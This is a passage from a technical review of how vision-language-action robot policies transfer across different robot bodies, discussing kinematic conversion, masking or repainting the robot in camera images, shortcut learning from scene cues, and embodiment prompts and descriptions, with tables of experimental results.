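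Averaged over all the robots, CrossFormer scored 73%, and versions of the architecture trained only on the target robot's data scored 67%. Doshi and colleagues conclude that training on mixed data did no harm, but acknowledge that it did not yet bring significant transfer between embodiments. They also argue that engineers need not align different robots' actions by hand, because CrossFormer outperformed an earlier policy that did so. However, that policy failed every trial on the WidowX, and Doshi and colleagues suspect that it had learned too little from the third-person camera view. If so, the WidowX result reflects the camera view more than the alignment of actions.

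The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) describes UniAct, in which a shared transformer chooses from a list of action codes common to all robots, and a separate decoder for each embodiment turns the code into a continuous command. These decoders, like heads, must learn this conversion from data. *Embedding Morphology into Transformers for Cross-Robot Policy Learning* (2026) notes that good performance on a new robot often requires more data and training, a replacement head, or both.

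### From a hand position to the motors

Motors turn joints, so they still cannot carry out a displacement given in centimetres. Inverse kinematics computes the joint angles that put the hand in a desired position and orientation. Forward kinematics computes where the hand is from the joint angles.

For a flat arm with two links of lengths *l*₁ and *l*₂ and a target at distance *r* from the shoulder, the bend at the elbow, *θ*, satisfies

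$$\cos\theta = \frac{r^2 - l_1^2 - l_2^2}{2\,l_1 l_2}.$$

To reach a target 50 centimetres from the shoulder, an arm with two 30-centimetre links must bend its elbow by about 67°, while an arm with links of 40 and 20 centimetres must bend it by about 72°. A policy that outputs the hand's position can give both arms the same command, because only the solver that converts this position into joint angles uses the link lengths. Each arm can also reach the target with its elbow bent the other way. Arms with seven joints can usually reach a target in infinitely many ways, so engineers give the solver extra criteria, such as staying close to the current posture.

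The low-level controller then has to make the joints follow. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' tasks, the robot inserts a peg into a slot with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. The policy outputs a velocity for the end-effector five times a second. An impedance controller tracks that output 1,000 times a second, moving the arm as though a spring and a damper connected it to the target. The controller can absorb much of the difference in weight and friction between two arms if engineers have tuned it for each. Lee and colleagues' experiment with the raised gain shows what happens when the tuning changes and nothing compensates.

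### Who chooses the body

Whoever starts a policy, or writes the script that starts it, typically has to specify the weights, a file of action statistics, a head if there are several, a geometric model of the robot and the network address of the machine.

Suppose two identical Franka arms, A and B, stand side by side. They can use the same statistics, head and geometric model, so only the address differs. If the operator replaces A's address with B's and switches the cameras too, B moves instead of A. Given the same image, instruction and random noise, the network produces the same output as before. Nothing in the weights represents A or B individually, and nothing could if the laboratory bought both arms after training ended.

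The operator's settings therefore include the statistics and the head, which fit the command to a kind of robot or to one dataset's conventions, and the address, which determines which individual machine receives it. Wrong statistics may make the intended arm move 5 centimetres when it should move one, while a wrong address makes another arm move the correct distance.

A head contains information about a kind of body, since 14 outputs trained on two-armed robots are of little use for controlling a quadruped. But the choice of head, like the choice of address, comes from outside the weights.

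### Cloak: commands for an absent robot

Piseno and colleagues take this approach further by connecting a policy for one robot to bodies that were absent from its fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned the VLA π0.5 on DROID, a collection of about 75,000 successful episodes, or 350 hours, from a Franka arm with a Robotiq two-jaw gripper. About 70,000 episodes remained after they filtered the data further and held some back for validation. The policy receives images from a wrist camera and an external camera, an instruction and the robot's joint positions. It outputs eight numbers, seven for the arm's joints and one for the gripper.

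A new gripper causes two problems for such a policy. It looks different, and it fills a large part of every wrist-camera image. Its joints and dimensions also differ, so the old joint commands put its fingertips in the wrong places.

Piseno and colleagues deal with the gripper's appearance by hiding the gripper from the network. Software computes the gripper's outline in the wrist image from its known shape, the joint readings and the camera's position. The network divides the image into 256 patches, and when the outline covers more than half of a patch, the other patches can no longer draw information from that patch. During training, the software also randomly adds rounded bars to the outline and cuts discs out of it, so that the policy does not learn to depend on one silhouette.

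To deal with the geometry, Piseno and colleagues translate between bodies through two fingertips:

$$\hat q_{\text{Franka}} \;\xrightarrow{\text{forward kinematics}}\; (\hat T_{\text{left}}, \hat T_{\text{right}}) \;\xrightarrow{\text{inverse kinematics}}\; \hat q_{\text{new}}.$$

The network outputs joint positions *q̂* for the Franka arm and its Robotiq gripper. Forward kinematics computes where those positions would put the gripper's two tips, and inverse kinematics finds joint positions that put the new robot's tips in the same places. On a five-fingered hand, the tips used are those of the thumb and middle finger. In practice, this calculation positions only the arm, and the network's gripper value sets the fingers somewhere between predefined open and closed poses.

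The software translates the joint readings in the reverse direction. It computes the joint positions a Franka would have if its gripper tips were where the new robot's fingertips are, and gives those positions to the network. Piseno and colleagues also built a camera mount for the hand so that its fingers appear in roughly the same place in the image as the old gripper did.

They tested the system, called Cloak-VLA, on four tasks: putting an object in a container, taking one out, moving one next to another, and folding or unfolding a towel. Each task had 12 randomised instances, reused for every policy, so each policy ran 48 trials on each body. They used the original gripper and three new bodies: a UMI gripper on the same arm, with a different colour, shape and opening; a YAM arm with its own gripper; and a Sharpa five-fingered hand on the Franka arm.

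| Policy | Original gripper | UMI gripper | YAM arm | Sharpa hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, fine-tuned on DROID, no mask | 77.1% | 37.5% | 43.8% | 16.7% |
| LAP-VLA, no mask | 75.0% | 31.2% | 29.2% | 31.2% |
| Cloak-VLA, undistorted outline in training | 70.8% | 62.5% | 58.3% | 39.6% |
| Cloak-VLA, new bodies' outlines added in training | 64.6% | 64.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Cloak-VLA | 75.0% | 68.8% | 70.8% | 62.5% |

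On the hand, Cloak-VLA completed 30 of 48 trials and the unmasked π0.5 completed eight. On the original gripper they completed 36 and 37, so the mask barely lowered success there. The standard errors on these success rates are roughly five to seven percentage points.

The unmasked π0.5 had the same fingertip translation on the new bodies. It often failed late in a task. With the UMI gripper, it never finished folding or unfolding a towel, but it scored 67% on a separate measure of partial progress, which means it grasped the towel every time. LAP-VLA is a less clean comparison because it is a separate model that represents actions as language, and Piseno and colleagues had to write some of its software for the new bodies themselves.

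They conclude that hiding the gripper helps the policy transfer to a new body more than aligning the actions does. The comparison with π0.5 shows that translation alone is not enough. But they did not test a masked policy without translation, so the experiment cannot show how much the mask would achieve by itself. The five-fingered hand needs some translation in any case, because the policy has no outputs for the hand's fingers.

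Removing the wrist camera is a simpler way to hide the gripper, but it worked badly. Training π0.5 without that camera cut its partial-credit score on the original gripper from 89.3% to 36.5%, so the policy needed the wrist view, though it didn't need to see the gripper.

Masking the gripper leaves a hole in the image, and the shape of the hole can affect the policy. Success on the hand was 62.5% when training included distorted outlines and 39.6% when it didn't. The evidence that distortion helps is weaker for the other two bodies, and on the UMI gripper the difference was only three trials out of 48. Piseno and colleagues also didn't mask the external camera's images, so the unfamiliar hand or arm still appeared in the network's input.

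Throughout these trials, the network receives joint readings that describe the source robot, a Franka with a Robotiq gripper, and outputs joint positions for that same robot. The YAM that actually moves has a different arm and gripper. The weights do embody facts about a particular kind of body, since the joint angles are right only for the Franka's link lengths. The commands still work on the YAM because the translation accounts for the difference.

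Within the limits of the method, the output that works for the source robot works for all four bodies, so the network does not need to distinguish them.

### Where the conversion runs out

A conversion can fail because the target is out of reach. For an arm with two 20-centimetre links and a target 50 centimetres away, the elbow equation gives a cosine of 2.125, and no angle has a cosine above 1. The solver can stretch the arm towards the target and stop 10 centimetres short, but it cannot determine whether to move the base first or use another arm.

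Piseno and colleagues had a small version of this problem. The UMI gripper's firmware crashed when the gripper could not reach its commanded position, as happened when it closed on the larger of their two cubes, so they used the smaller cube for those trials.

Matching two fingertips also leaves the rest of the body unmatched, so the new arm's elbow may hit a shelf even when its fingertips are exactly where the Franka's would have been. To keep the solver from jumping between postures, Piseno and colleagues biased it toward the wrist's initial orientation, but they note that this suppresses tilting movements that would suit some tasks better.

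Contacts and forces can require a different strategy altogether, which a conversion may have no way of supplying. If *u* is the network's output, *s* the robot's joint positions and *g* the conversion for body *e*, the command is

$$a = g_e(u, s).$$

This formula doesn't include the image, so if two scenes lead to the same *u* and *s*, the robot receives the same command in both. A strong arm might lift an empty carton and a full one with the same movement, while a weaker arm can lift the empty carton but has to drag the full one. Even if a label on the carton says "full", training on the strong arm doesn't teach a network to output different commands for the two, and the conversion can't recover a difference that is missing from the network's output.

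A learned head receives more information. CrossFormer's heads read internal vectors of 512 numbers, which may still contain the information on the label. A head could therefore learn to drag the full carton with the weaker arm, but only if it is trained on demonstrations from that arm. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* uses this approach for human hands and robots, giving each embodiment its own small networks for reading the body's state and producing actions.

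A conversion also cannot add skills that the policy never learned. Cloak-VLA uses the five-fingered hand as a two-jaw gripper, and Piseno and colleagues do not claim that it can turn an object over between its fingers. The demonstrations came from a gripper that could not do this, and the conversion does not command the fingers individually.

A policy can also lack a skill when the conversion is correct. Ghosh and colleagues tested a small version of Octo on the WidowX, an arm in its training data. It succeeded in 85% of trials on familiar tasks and 80% with new objects, but only 40% in new surroundings. It succeeded in 5% of trials on two skills that the WidowX data did not contain, tipping a cup onto its side and putting a block into a slot. The arm and its action format were the same in all trials, so a mismatch between output and body cannot explain the drop.

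## What cameras and joint sensors give away about the body

If robots still need different outputs after the conversion, a network that isn't told which body it controls has to tell them apart from camera images, an instruction and often joint readings. These inputs can reveal the robot's body, but they can also reveal the laboratory where people recorded the demonstrations, and in training data the two are usually correlated.

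### What reaches the network

A camera beside the table usually captures the arm, and a wrist camera captures the gripper, which Piseno and colleagues hide from their policy. The network turns the image into numbers patch by patch, so a white gripper and a black one produce different numbers in the same place. The image also depends on the camera's position, which determines where a cup appears and how large it looks, and on the table, the wall behind it and the lighting.

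Joint readings enter the network as a list of numbers. A Franka arm has seven joints and a UR5, another common arm, has six, so the length of the list can identify the arm. The values can also identify it. For example, if one robot's elbow stops at 150°, a reading of 170° rules that robot out.

Even after padding the list of joint readings to a common length, a run of zeros in place of a second arm's readings identifies a single-armed robot. A training mask like the one in *Qwen-VLA* (2026) covers only the empty entries in the output, so the network still receives the zeros in its input unless engineers mask the joint readings too.

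Even the instruction can hint at which body the policy controls. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) found little overlap between the instructions in the datasets that make up Open X-Embodiment. A request to put a spoon on a towel therefore suggests the Bridge dataset, and so a WidowX, while a request to pick up a Coke can suggests Google's robot.

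One way to sort these cues is to ask what would happen to them if the robot moved to another laboratory.

| Cue | How it enters | After the robot moves |
|---|---|---|
| Visible arm or gripper | Pixels | Goes with the robot |
| Number and range of joint readings | Numbers in the state list | Goes with the robot |
| Empty slots in a padded state list | Zeros in fixed places | Goes with the robot if the layout stays the same |
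| Position of a fixed camera | Where objects appear in the image, and their size | Stays with the laboratory |
| Background and lighting | Pixels | Stays with the laboratory |
| Wording of instructions | Words | Stays with the people who wrote them |

### Robot or laboratory?

Xing and colleagues ran the first image of each episode in 27 Open X-Embodiment datasets through two pretrained image encoders. The datasets formed clusters that barely overlapped, whereas ordinary vision datasets mixed together. A network could therefore tell most of these robot datasets apart without a label. But the encoders processed the whole image, so the differences could come from the robot, the table or the camera angle.

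Xing and colleagues call it shortcut learning when a policy relies on features that have no bearing on the correct action. They analyse two datasets of equal size. Let *u* be what matters for the task, such as the object's position, and *v* something that doesn't, such as the viewpoint. If the datasets share no values of either, and *u* and *v* are independent within each dataset, then

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4},$$

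where *C* is the sum of the entropies of *u* and *v* within the two datasets. The mutual information *I(u, v)* is exactly 1 bit, because the viewpoint reveals the dataset and nothing more about the task. With no variety inside the datasets, *C* is 0 and the ratio is 1. With *C* = 12 bits, the ratio falls to a quarter.

Xing and colleagues conclude that variety weakens the shortcut. Variety may well make the shortcut harder to learn, but the viewpoint still identifies the dataset with certainty. Only overlap between the datasets can remove that information.

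Their experiment on a real arm shows a policy relying on such a cue. They fine-tuned the VLA π0 on two sets of demonstrations, one pairing viewpoint A with instruction C and the other pairing viewpoint B with instruction D. When they then gave instruction D from viewpoint A, the policy carried out C. Across the new pairings, it succeeded only 20% of the time. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised success to 75% and eliminated the reliance on viewpoint. When they instead generated each scene synthetically from the other viewpoint, success rose to 55%.

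More variety in the training data can also make a policy generalize worse. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and one small VLA's success rate on new pairings of viewpoint and task dropped to zero. The same could happen with bodies. Adding ten robots, each with its own table and tasks, gives a network ten more ways to infer the task from the scenery.

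They list the type of robot arm among the factors that shape an image but did not vary it, and they acknowledge that they can't say which features policies trained on Open X-Embodiment rely on. Their definition also assumes that the irrelevant feature really is irrelevant. RT-X had no robot label and mixed positions with velocities, so a camera angle that identified the dataset would have indicated which of the two to output. The same cue can be a harmful shortcut for choosing the task and the only available guide to the units. It is unreliable as a guide because moving the camera doesn't change what the robot's controller accepts.

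### Painting the training robot over the new one

*Mirage* (Chen, Hari and colleagues, 2024) directly changes the robot's appearance in the camera image. The software computes which pixels show the new robot, erases them and fills the gap from the surrounding image. It then renders the training robot with its gripper in the same position and pastes it in. The policy receives an image of the robot it was trained on and outputs that robot's next movement. The new robot moves its gripper to where that movement would have taken the training robot's gripper.

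They trained policies on a simulated Franka, using images and the gripper's position, and ran them on a UR5e with a different two-jaw gripper.

| Task | Franka | UR5e, exact picture of a Franka | UR5e, repainted by Mirage | UR5e, own appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 97% | 98% | 76% | 0% |
| Stack | 97% | 95% | 80% | 5% |
| Can pick-and-place | 94% | 56% | 48% | 1% |
| Two-piece assembly | 99% | 99% | 100% | 2% |
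| Square peg insertion | 70% | 69% | 52% | 3% |

The last three columns use the same UR5e and differ only in the images, so the fall from 98% to 0% on the lifting task is entirely an effect of appearance. Much of that effect comes from the gripper. When the UR5e carried a Franka gripper, the policies succeeded in 13–55% of trials without repainting. Policies that received only images did better on lifting, assembly and peg insertion (33–85%) but failed every trial of stacking and the can task.

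Chen and colleagues tested four tasks on a real UR5: putting a toy tiger in a bowl, opening a drawer, stacking cups, and loading and closing a toaster oven. The policies scored 90%, 80%, 80% and 60% on the Franka but failed every trial on the UR5. With Mirage, they scored 90%, 60%, 50% and 30% on the UR5. Repainting without converting between the two robots' coordinate frames left success at zero on all four tasks, because the frames also differed, in one case by a quarter turn.

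Misleading sensor readings can reduce a policy's success as much as misleading camera images can. Shifting the height reading by 2 centimetres lowered success on the tiger task to 70%, and a 5-centimetre shift lowered it to 20%.

### Training on many appearances

Mirage leaves the policy unchanged and repaints every image while the robot is working. *RoVi-Aug* (2024), by Chen, Xu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Mirage, moves the repainting into training. An image-generating model replaces the robot in each demonstration with another robot in the same pose, and a second model redraws the scene from a different viewpoint. The recorded commands stay the same. At run time the policy receives unaltered images.

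One study recorded 150 demonstrations of each task on a Franka or a UR5 arm and tested the policy on the other arm, with ten trials for each reported result.

| Task | Trained on → tested on | No augmentation | Mirage | Robot repainted in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | Franka → UR5 | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Put a toy tiger in a bowl | Franka → UR5 | 0% | 90% | 80% |
| Stack cups | Franka → UR5 | 0% | 50% | 30% |
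| Sweep a cloth | UR5 → Franka | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Move the tiger between bowls | UR5 → Franka | 40% | 70% | 80% |

The cameras were in matching positions in these trials. When Chen and colleagues also moved the camera by 10 centimetres and 20°, a policy trained only on repainted robots never swept the cloth successfully. A policy also trained on varied viewpoints succeeded in 80% of trials.

In *OXE-AugE*, Ji, Polavaram and colleagues (2025) extended repainting to much of Open X-Embodiment. They repainted 16 of its datasets with up to nine robots each, producing more than 4.4 million trajectories. They rendered the new robot in a simulator instead of generating it, and shifted its base until it could reach every gripper position in the recording. If no base position worked, they discarded the trajectory.

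Ji and colleagues tested OpenVLA and π0 on real robots in four tasks, three of them from Bridge. Fine-tuning on all the repainted robots instead of the original Bridge data raised success by an average of 24% for OpenVLA and 45% for π0. The test robots were a Franka with its standard gripper and a Franka with a modified Robotiq gripper fitted with coloured pads. The standard Franka was one of the nine painted robots, so only the padded gripper was new in appearance, although Ji and colleagues describe the gains as being on unseen combinations of robot and gripper. With the padded gripper, the two policies reached 75% and 82% success.

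Ji and colleagues got cleaner evidence about new bodies in simulation. They painted four other arms into Franka demonstrations, left one of the four out of training and tested on it, with 100 trials per task. Policies trained on the other three did much better on the missing arm than policies trained on the Franka alone, and often about as well as a policy trained only on pictures of the missing arm.

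### Using a cue or being thrown by a picture

Chen and colleagues attribute the gains from Mirage to restoring the kind of input the policy was trained on. The experiment doesn't show that a policy uses its arm's appearance to decide which commands to send, because the source policies were trained on only one robot. The robot's appearance had never distinguished one set of commands from another, and the policies had no UR5 commands to switch to when a UR5 appeared.

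Other changes that leave the body alone reduce performance by a comparable amount. In the RoVi-Aug experiments, a policy that always put the tiger in the bowl on its own Franka never did so after the camera moved 10 centimetres and turned 20°. In Ji and colleagues' simulations, training with pictures of other robots improved the policy even on the *original* Franka when they added shadows or black rectangles to the image. Part of the benefit of repainting is therefore that the policy copes better with unusual images in general.

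Pre-training on data from a robot may not be enough to prevent failure either. Octo's pre-training data included both Franka and UR5 arms. After Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on their Franka demonstrations and aligned the coordinate frames, its success rate with the UR5 was 10% on one task and zero on the other three. Fine-tuning had probably narrowed what it could handle.

There is a further possibility, which I think is easy to overlook in these results.

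A policy may need to see the gripper simply to judge how far its fingertips are from the cup. An image that misplaces the gripper gives the wrong distance, whichever robot the gripper belongs to. Shifting Mirage's painted robot by about 30 pixels lowered success on the tiger task to 50%. When Ji and colleagues replaced their simulator's images with generated ones, in which the gripper was sometimes misplaced, success fell by 27–30%.

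A policy can sometimes work on an unfamiliar arm. *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) replaced a simulated UR5 with a Fanuc arm and changed the base position and the gripper's coordinate frame. Policies with conventional action formats failed completely without further training, while one whose format accounted for the changed frames kept a high success rate. All the policies were tested on the same unfamiliar arm, so its appearance alone can't explain the failures.

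*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that six models averaged 60.35% under changes it describes as "robot appearance or embodiment". It takes those changes from *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which defines them as changes to the arm's starting pose. Despite the label, the figure therefore doesn't measure how the models handle a robot that looks different. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tests nine VLAs on changes to the hardware setup, such as moved cameras and worn gripper pads, and reports each kind of change separately.

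A predictor that reads a network's internal numbers can also be accurate for the wrong reason. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, trained a simple predictor to read a drawer's position from the internal numbers of SmolVLA, a small VLA. On ordinary recordings it was off by 5.6 millimetres on average. When they moved the drawer and held the robot still, the prediction changed by only 18% of the true distance. The robot's pose and the drawer's position change together in ordinary recordings, so a predictor can do well there without responding much to the drawer. A predictor of robot type could similarly be responding to the table instead of the robot.

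Xing and colleagues' test with two viewpoints avoids the problem of unfamiliar images. The policy had already seen both viewpoints and both instructions, and only the pairing was new. When it erred, it carried out the task that had been paired with the viewpoint, a pattern that general confusion would not be expected to produce.

The equivalent test for bodies is to swap the appearance of two training robots that require different outputs, such as the two from the cup example, where the same 1-centimetre movement had a rescaled output of 0.5 for the first robot and 0.1 for the second. An experimenter could edit the camera image to show the second robot in place of the first, leaving the table, camera and sensor readings unchanged. An output near 0.1 would mean that the policy follows the robot's appearance, and an output near 0.5 would mean that it follows something else. Scattered outputs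 would suggest that the edited image had disrupted the policy.

Painting the first robot over itself would show how much harm the painting does. The harm can be considerable, since the success rate in the lifting task was 76% with Mirage's pictures and 98% with exact ones. Mirage, RoVi-Aug and OXE-AugE can't provide this test as they stand, because all three align the robots' commands, so the correct output is the same for both robots.

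### When indifference to appearance costs performance

Repainting the robot in training images breaks the link between its appearance and its commands. Each recorded movement appears in several versions, each showing a different robot, so the robot's appearance no longer helps predict the movement and the best policy does not use it.

A policy doesn't need to know which robot it controls if the same commands work on all of them. Chen and colleagues trained one policy on demonstrations of two tiger tasks, one performed by a Franka and the other by a UR5, and edited the images in each set to show the other robot. The policy succeeded in 60–80% of trials on every combination of robot and task. Both arms used the same gripper movements, so the policy could issue the same commands to either.

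Suppose engineers repaint the two robots that need 0.5 and 0.1 so that they look the same, but don't align their commands first. If the robots contribute equal amounts of data and nothing else tells them apart, each picture appears equally often with each of the two outputs. The policy loses the one bit of information that the robots' appearance supplied. Trained on squared error, it outputs 0.3 for both. The first robot, with a range of ±2 centimetres, moves 0.6 centimetres and stops short of the cup, while the second, with a range of ±10 centimetres, moves 3 centimetres and knocks the cup over.

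Aligning the commands prevents this failure, but some robots need to move the hand differently. In a simulated test without images, Chen and colleagues' Mirage study used a Franka policy to control the Jaco, an arm with a three-jaw gripper. With a Franka gripper attached, the Jaco succeeded at the can task in 96% of trials and at the two-piece assembly in 90%. With its own gripper, success fell to 55% and 34%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the three-jaw gripper needing a different grasp.

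OXE-AugE includes original recordings of the three-jawed Jaco, but it also paints the Jaco over demonstrations from two-jaw grippers, so an image of three jaws may accompany a grasp that suits two. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes similar strategies for all robots and neglects differences in dynamics and contact. That assumption may be harmless for picking up a carrot, but a policy for fitting a peg should retain the visual information that its gripper has a third jaw.

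When RoVi-Aug's training used its widest range of camera positions, success from the original position fell from 100% to 70–80%. Chen and colleagues suggest that this happened because the policy had seen fewer examples of each position. A policy trained with a fixed camera can also learn a single mapping from pixels to places on the table, whereas one trained on many viewpoints must infer that mapping from the image. The size of the drop is uncertain because each figure comes from ten trials, so the difference is only two or three failures.

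Appearance does not reveal every difference between robot bodies. For example, two arms that look identical can have different controllers.

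## Telling the network which robot it has

A network can tell apart two identical-looking arms with different controllers if engineers add an input that identifies each arm. The input can be a name or a description of the robot's physical properties. For robots in the training data, either can remove the excess loss that comes from not knowing the body. The two differ when the network has to control a robot it has never controlled before.

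### Names as text, numbers and learned vectors

*Qwen-VLA* describes the robot in ordinary text. Every training example starts with a short passage that begins "The robot is" and gives a tag such as WidowX, followed by the number of arms. The passage mentions a waist or a mobile base if the robot has one, then gives the control frequency, the number of actions to predict and the task. The vision-language model processes this text together with the images. Its internal vectors then enter an action decoder of about 1.15 billion parameters, which turns random noise into a sequence of movements. The decoder uses the same weights for every robot, with no separate heads for different robots.

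The model relies heavily on the prompt in this design, because each dataset keeps its original kind of command and fills the output vector from the left. The third number in that vector, for example, is a change in height for the WidowX and a joint angle for the Galaxea R1, a two-armed robot. The Qwen team calls the prompt the "sole interface" through which the model learns such conventions.

However, the template has no field for the command convention. Some Franka recordings in the training data use relative gripper movements as commands, and others use absolute joint positions. Unless the tags differ, "The robot is Franka Panda with single arm" describes both. The control frequency or the images may distinguish them. If nothing did, and the two conventions were equally common, the network could lose up to one bit even though the prompt named the arm correctly.

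In the first stage of training, the Qwen team trains the decoder to produce movements from text alone. They generated about 7.2 million simulated trajectories for this stage on six arms, including the Franka and the UR5e. Without images, the network can tell the arms apart only from the prompt, so it can't easily ignore the prompt. Later stages add images, and the network might then rely on those instead. The published scores, such as 97.9% on the simulated benchmark LIBERO, are for the whole system, so we can't tell from them how much the finished network uses the prompt.

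The prompt refers to "the robot" in the third person, and the same words could describe a machine in another building. They affect the correct arm because engineers feed them to a neural network whose output goes to that arm. Two Frankas get the same prompt, so it identifies only the kind of robot, and the network address determines which individual robot receives the output.

*GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses an ID for each of 16 types of robot. A projection module combines the ID with the joint readings and passes the result to the shared network. A mask marks which readings the robot actually has, so the network can distinguish a missing joint from a joint at zero. The values are also in a fixed order: left arm, right arm, head, waist, then base or legs. A value's position therefore gives the network some of the information that Qwen-VLA has to supply in its prompt.

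Besides the ID, GigaBrain-0.7 gives each type of robot its own input and output projections in a mostly shared action decoder. These convert between the robot's native actions and the decoder's internal vectors. As with CrossFormer's heads, something outside the shared weights has to select the projections that match the robot. If GigaBrain-0.7 beat a model with neither the ID nor the projections, that alone wouldn't show which of them had helped.

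Some robot names also appear in far more training episodes than others. The data contains 866,864 episodes from the Maker H01, the GigaBrain team's own robot, and 857 from the AI2 Alphabot 2, so the network has about a thousandth as many episodes from which to learn anything specific to the Alphabot.

In *X-VLA*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) use soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that enter the network as a text prompt would. Training adjusts these numbers along with the network's weights, so nobody writes them by hand. In the abstract, they assign a separate set to "each distinct data source" but then call the sets embodiment-specific. The model's documentation, published by 2toINF as *X-VLA 0.9B (Libero Edition)*, describes one set for each distinct embodiment.

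These are equivalent only if every robot has exactly one dataset. If soft prompts are assigned by data source, two laboratories with identical Frankas have two prompts, and each can encode its laboratory's camera placement, units and operators' habits. This may well be useful, since units were part of what RT-X's network had to infer without a label. But such a prompt identifies a dataset rather than a robot, so it isn't clear which prompt one of those Frankas should use when it moves to a third laboratory.

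Google DeepMind's technical report on Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) describes one model that controls a two-armed ALOHA, a two-armed Franka and the Apollo humanoid. The report doesn't appear to specify what input, if any, identifies the robot.

### Why a new robot needs more than a name

Suppose robots A, B and C move 0.5, 1 and 2 centimetres per unit of command. To move 1 centimetre, they need commands of 2, 1 and 0.5. A network that receives each robot's name can memorize all three commands. A fourth robot, D, moves 0.8 centimetres per unit and needs a command of 1.25. No training example contained the name D, so if names are learned vectors, D's vector still has its arbitrary starting values.

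A network that received the response as a number could have learned that the right command is 1 divided by that number, which is 1.25 for D. Even a cruder network that interpolated linearly between robots A and B would output 1.4 and move D 1.12 centimetres, which is 12% too far.

The straight line fails outside the range of the training robots. For a robot that moves 4 centimetres per unit, extending the line through B and C gives a command of −0.5, and the robot moves 2 centimetres in the wrong direction. A description therefore helps only if the network has learned how the command depends on the property described, which usually requires training robots with values of that property both above and below the new robot's.

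A name can sometimes help with a new robot. A vision-language model may have been trained on text about the UR5e before it ever controls one, and "dual arms" in the Qwen-VLA prompt already describes the robot a little. An operator can also give the new robot a familiar robot's name, which is false but works tolerably if the two robots are similar. If robot D is given the name B, for example, the policy sends it a command of 1 and it moves 0.8 centimetres. If the policy has a camera, it can make up the rest at the next step.

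In *Hardware Conditioned Policies* (2018), Chen, Murali and Gupta tried two ways of describing a robot to its policy. In the first, they gave the policy an encoding of the arm's kinematic structure, and it could control some new arms without further training. For tasks that depended on properties such as mass and friction, they instead learned a vector for each robot, so they had to fit a new vector for each new robot.

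Robot-specific output heads have a similar drawback, since engineers typically have to fine-tune them for a new body, as *X-DiffVLA* (2026) notes. *LAP* (2026) still describes generalization across embodiments as a significant limitation of the best VLAs, and X-VLA is among the models it tests on new robots.

### A description that helped only during training

In *H-Zero*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the policy itself a description of the robot. They used reinforcement learning to train a walking policy on three simulated humanoid robots. The description covers each joint's limits, rotation axis, stiffness, damping and maximum torque, and each body part's mass, inertia and shape. The policy also receives the last five steps of observations, which may reveal something about the body.

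They tried giving the description to the policy, to the value function alone, and to neither. The value function is a second network that estimates how much reward the robot will collect from its present state. Training strengthens actions that turn out better than that estimate.

A value function predicts points more accurately when it receives a description of the robot's body. Suppose one humanoid typically collects 50 points and another 30. Without the description, the value function might predict 40 for both, so ordinary actions would look good on the first robot and bad on the second. With the description, it can predict 50 and 30, so comparing the actual score with the prediction reflects the action instead of the robot. Engineers need the value function only during training, so the policy that later controls the robot never receives the description.

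Lin and colleagues tested 11 robots that were not in the training set: eight humanoids and three four-legged robots standing upright. For each robot, they measured the share of the time limit that passed before the trial ended, usually because the robot fell.

| What receives the description | Mean, 11 new robots | Mean, 8 new humanoids | Adam | Atom | T1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value function only | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
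| Nothing | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Policy | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.62 |

These means are recalculated from the results for individual robots. Lin and colleagues report averages of 0.54 and 0.41 for the last two rows, but those include the three training robots, on which every version scored close to 1.

The policy generally did worse with the description than without it. Atom, a humanoid, stayed upright for nearly the whole trial without a description but for 8% of it with one. The description did help T1, raising its score from 0.38 to 0.62.

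The likely reason is that the policy had only three robots to learn from. Lin and colleagues varied masses and motor properties during training, but not the robots' geometry or structure. When they plotted the descriptions, each robot's formed a cluster, and these stayed separate even when the random variation was four times the usual range. A policy can therefore treat each cluster as a robot's name. A new robot's description then falls in none of the clusters, which leaves the policy in much the same position as the network that receives the name D.

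Adding a different kind of body to the training set had a much larger effect on the four-legged robots. When the policy was trained only on the three humanoids, the Go2 completed 15% of its trial and the Aliengo 3%. When Lin and colleagues added one four-legged robot, the A1, those figures rose to 99% and 70%, although the policy still received no description of the robot.

These scores measure whether a robot keeps walking, so a robot can score well while following its speed command badly. Lin and colleagues also report one score per robot without the spread between training runs, so the size of each difference is uncertain.

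### One description for each joint

H-Zero puts all the properties in one fixed-length list. Other designs describe the body one part at a time, so the same network can process a robot with eight joints or twelve. MetaMorph (Gupta, Fan and colleagues, 2022) used a transformer in this way to control modular robots in simulation.

In *One Policy to Run Them All* (2024), Bohlinger, Czechmanowski and colleagues applied the idea to two-legged and four-legged robots with an architecture called URMA. Each joint has readings *o*<sub>j</sub>, such as its angle and speed, and a fixed description *d*<sub>j</sub>, such as its axis and torque limit. In simplified form, the encoder computes

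$$z = \sum_j w(d_j) \odot h(o_j),$$

where *h* turns the readings into a vector and *w* uses the description to weight each entry of that vector. The sum *z* has the same length however many joints there are. A decoder then takes *z* and each joint's description and outputs a command for that joint. The description therefore also identifies where in the body a reading comes from, and the order in which the joints are listed doesn't matter.

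*PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) retrained both systems and compared them with its own, which reads the robot's standard model file and creates one token for each joint and its attached link. The token includes the link's mass and inertia and the joint's position and recent movement. A mask restricts how information passes between tokens, based on which parts are physically connected, and a separate recurrent network summarizes the robot's recent history.

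Oh and colleagues also trained a version that received the same descriptive features as one flat list. They trained each method three times and tested it for 100 episodes per robot, with forward speed commands of up to 2 metres per second. The figures are speed errors in metres per second on robots not in the training set.

| New robot | PolyMorph | Flat list | MetaMorph | URMA |
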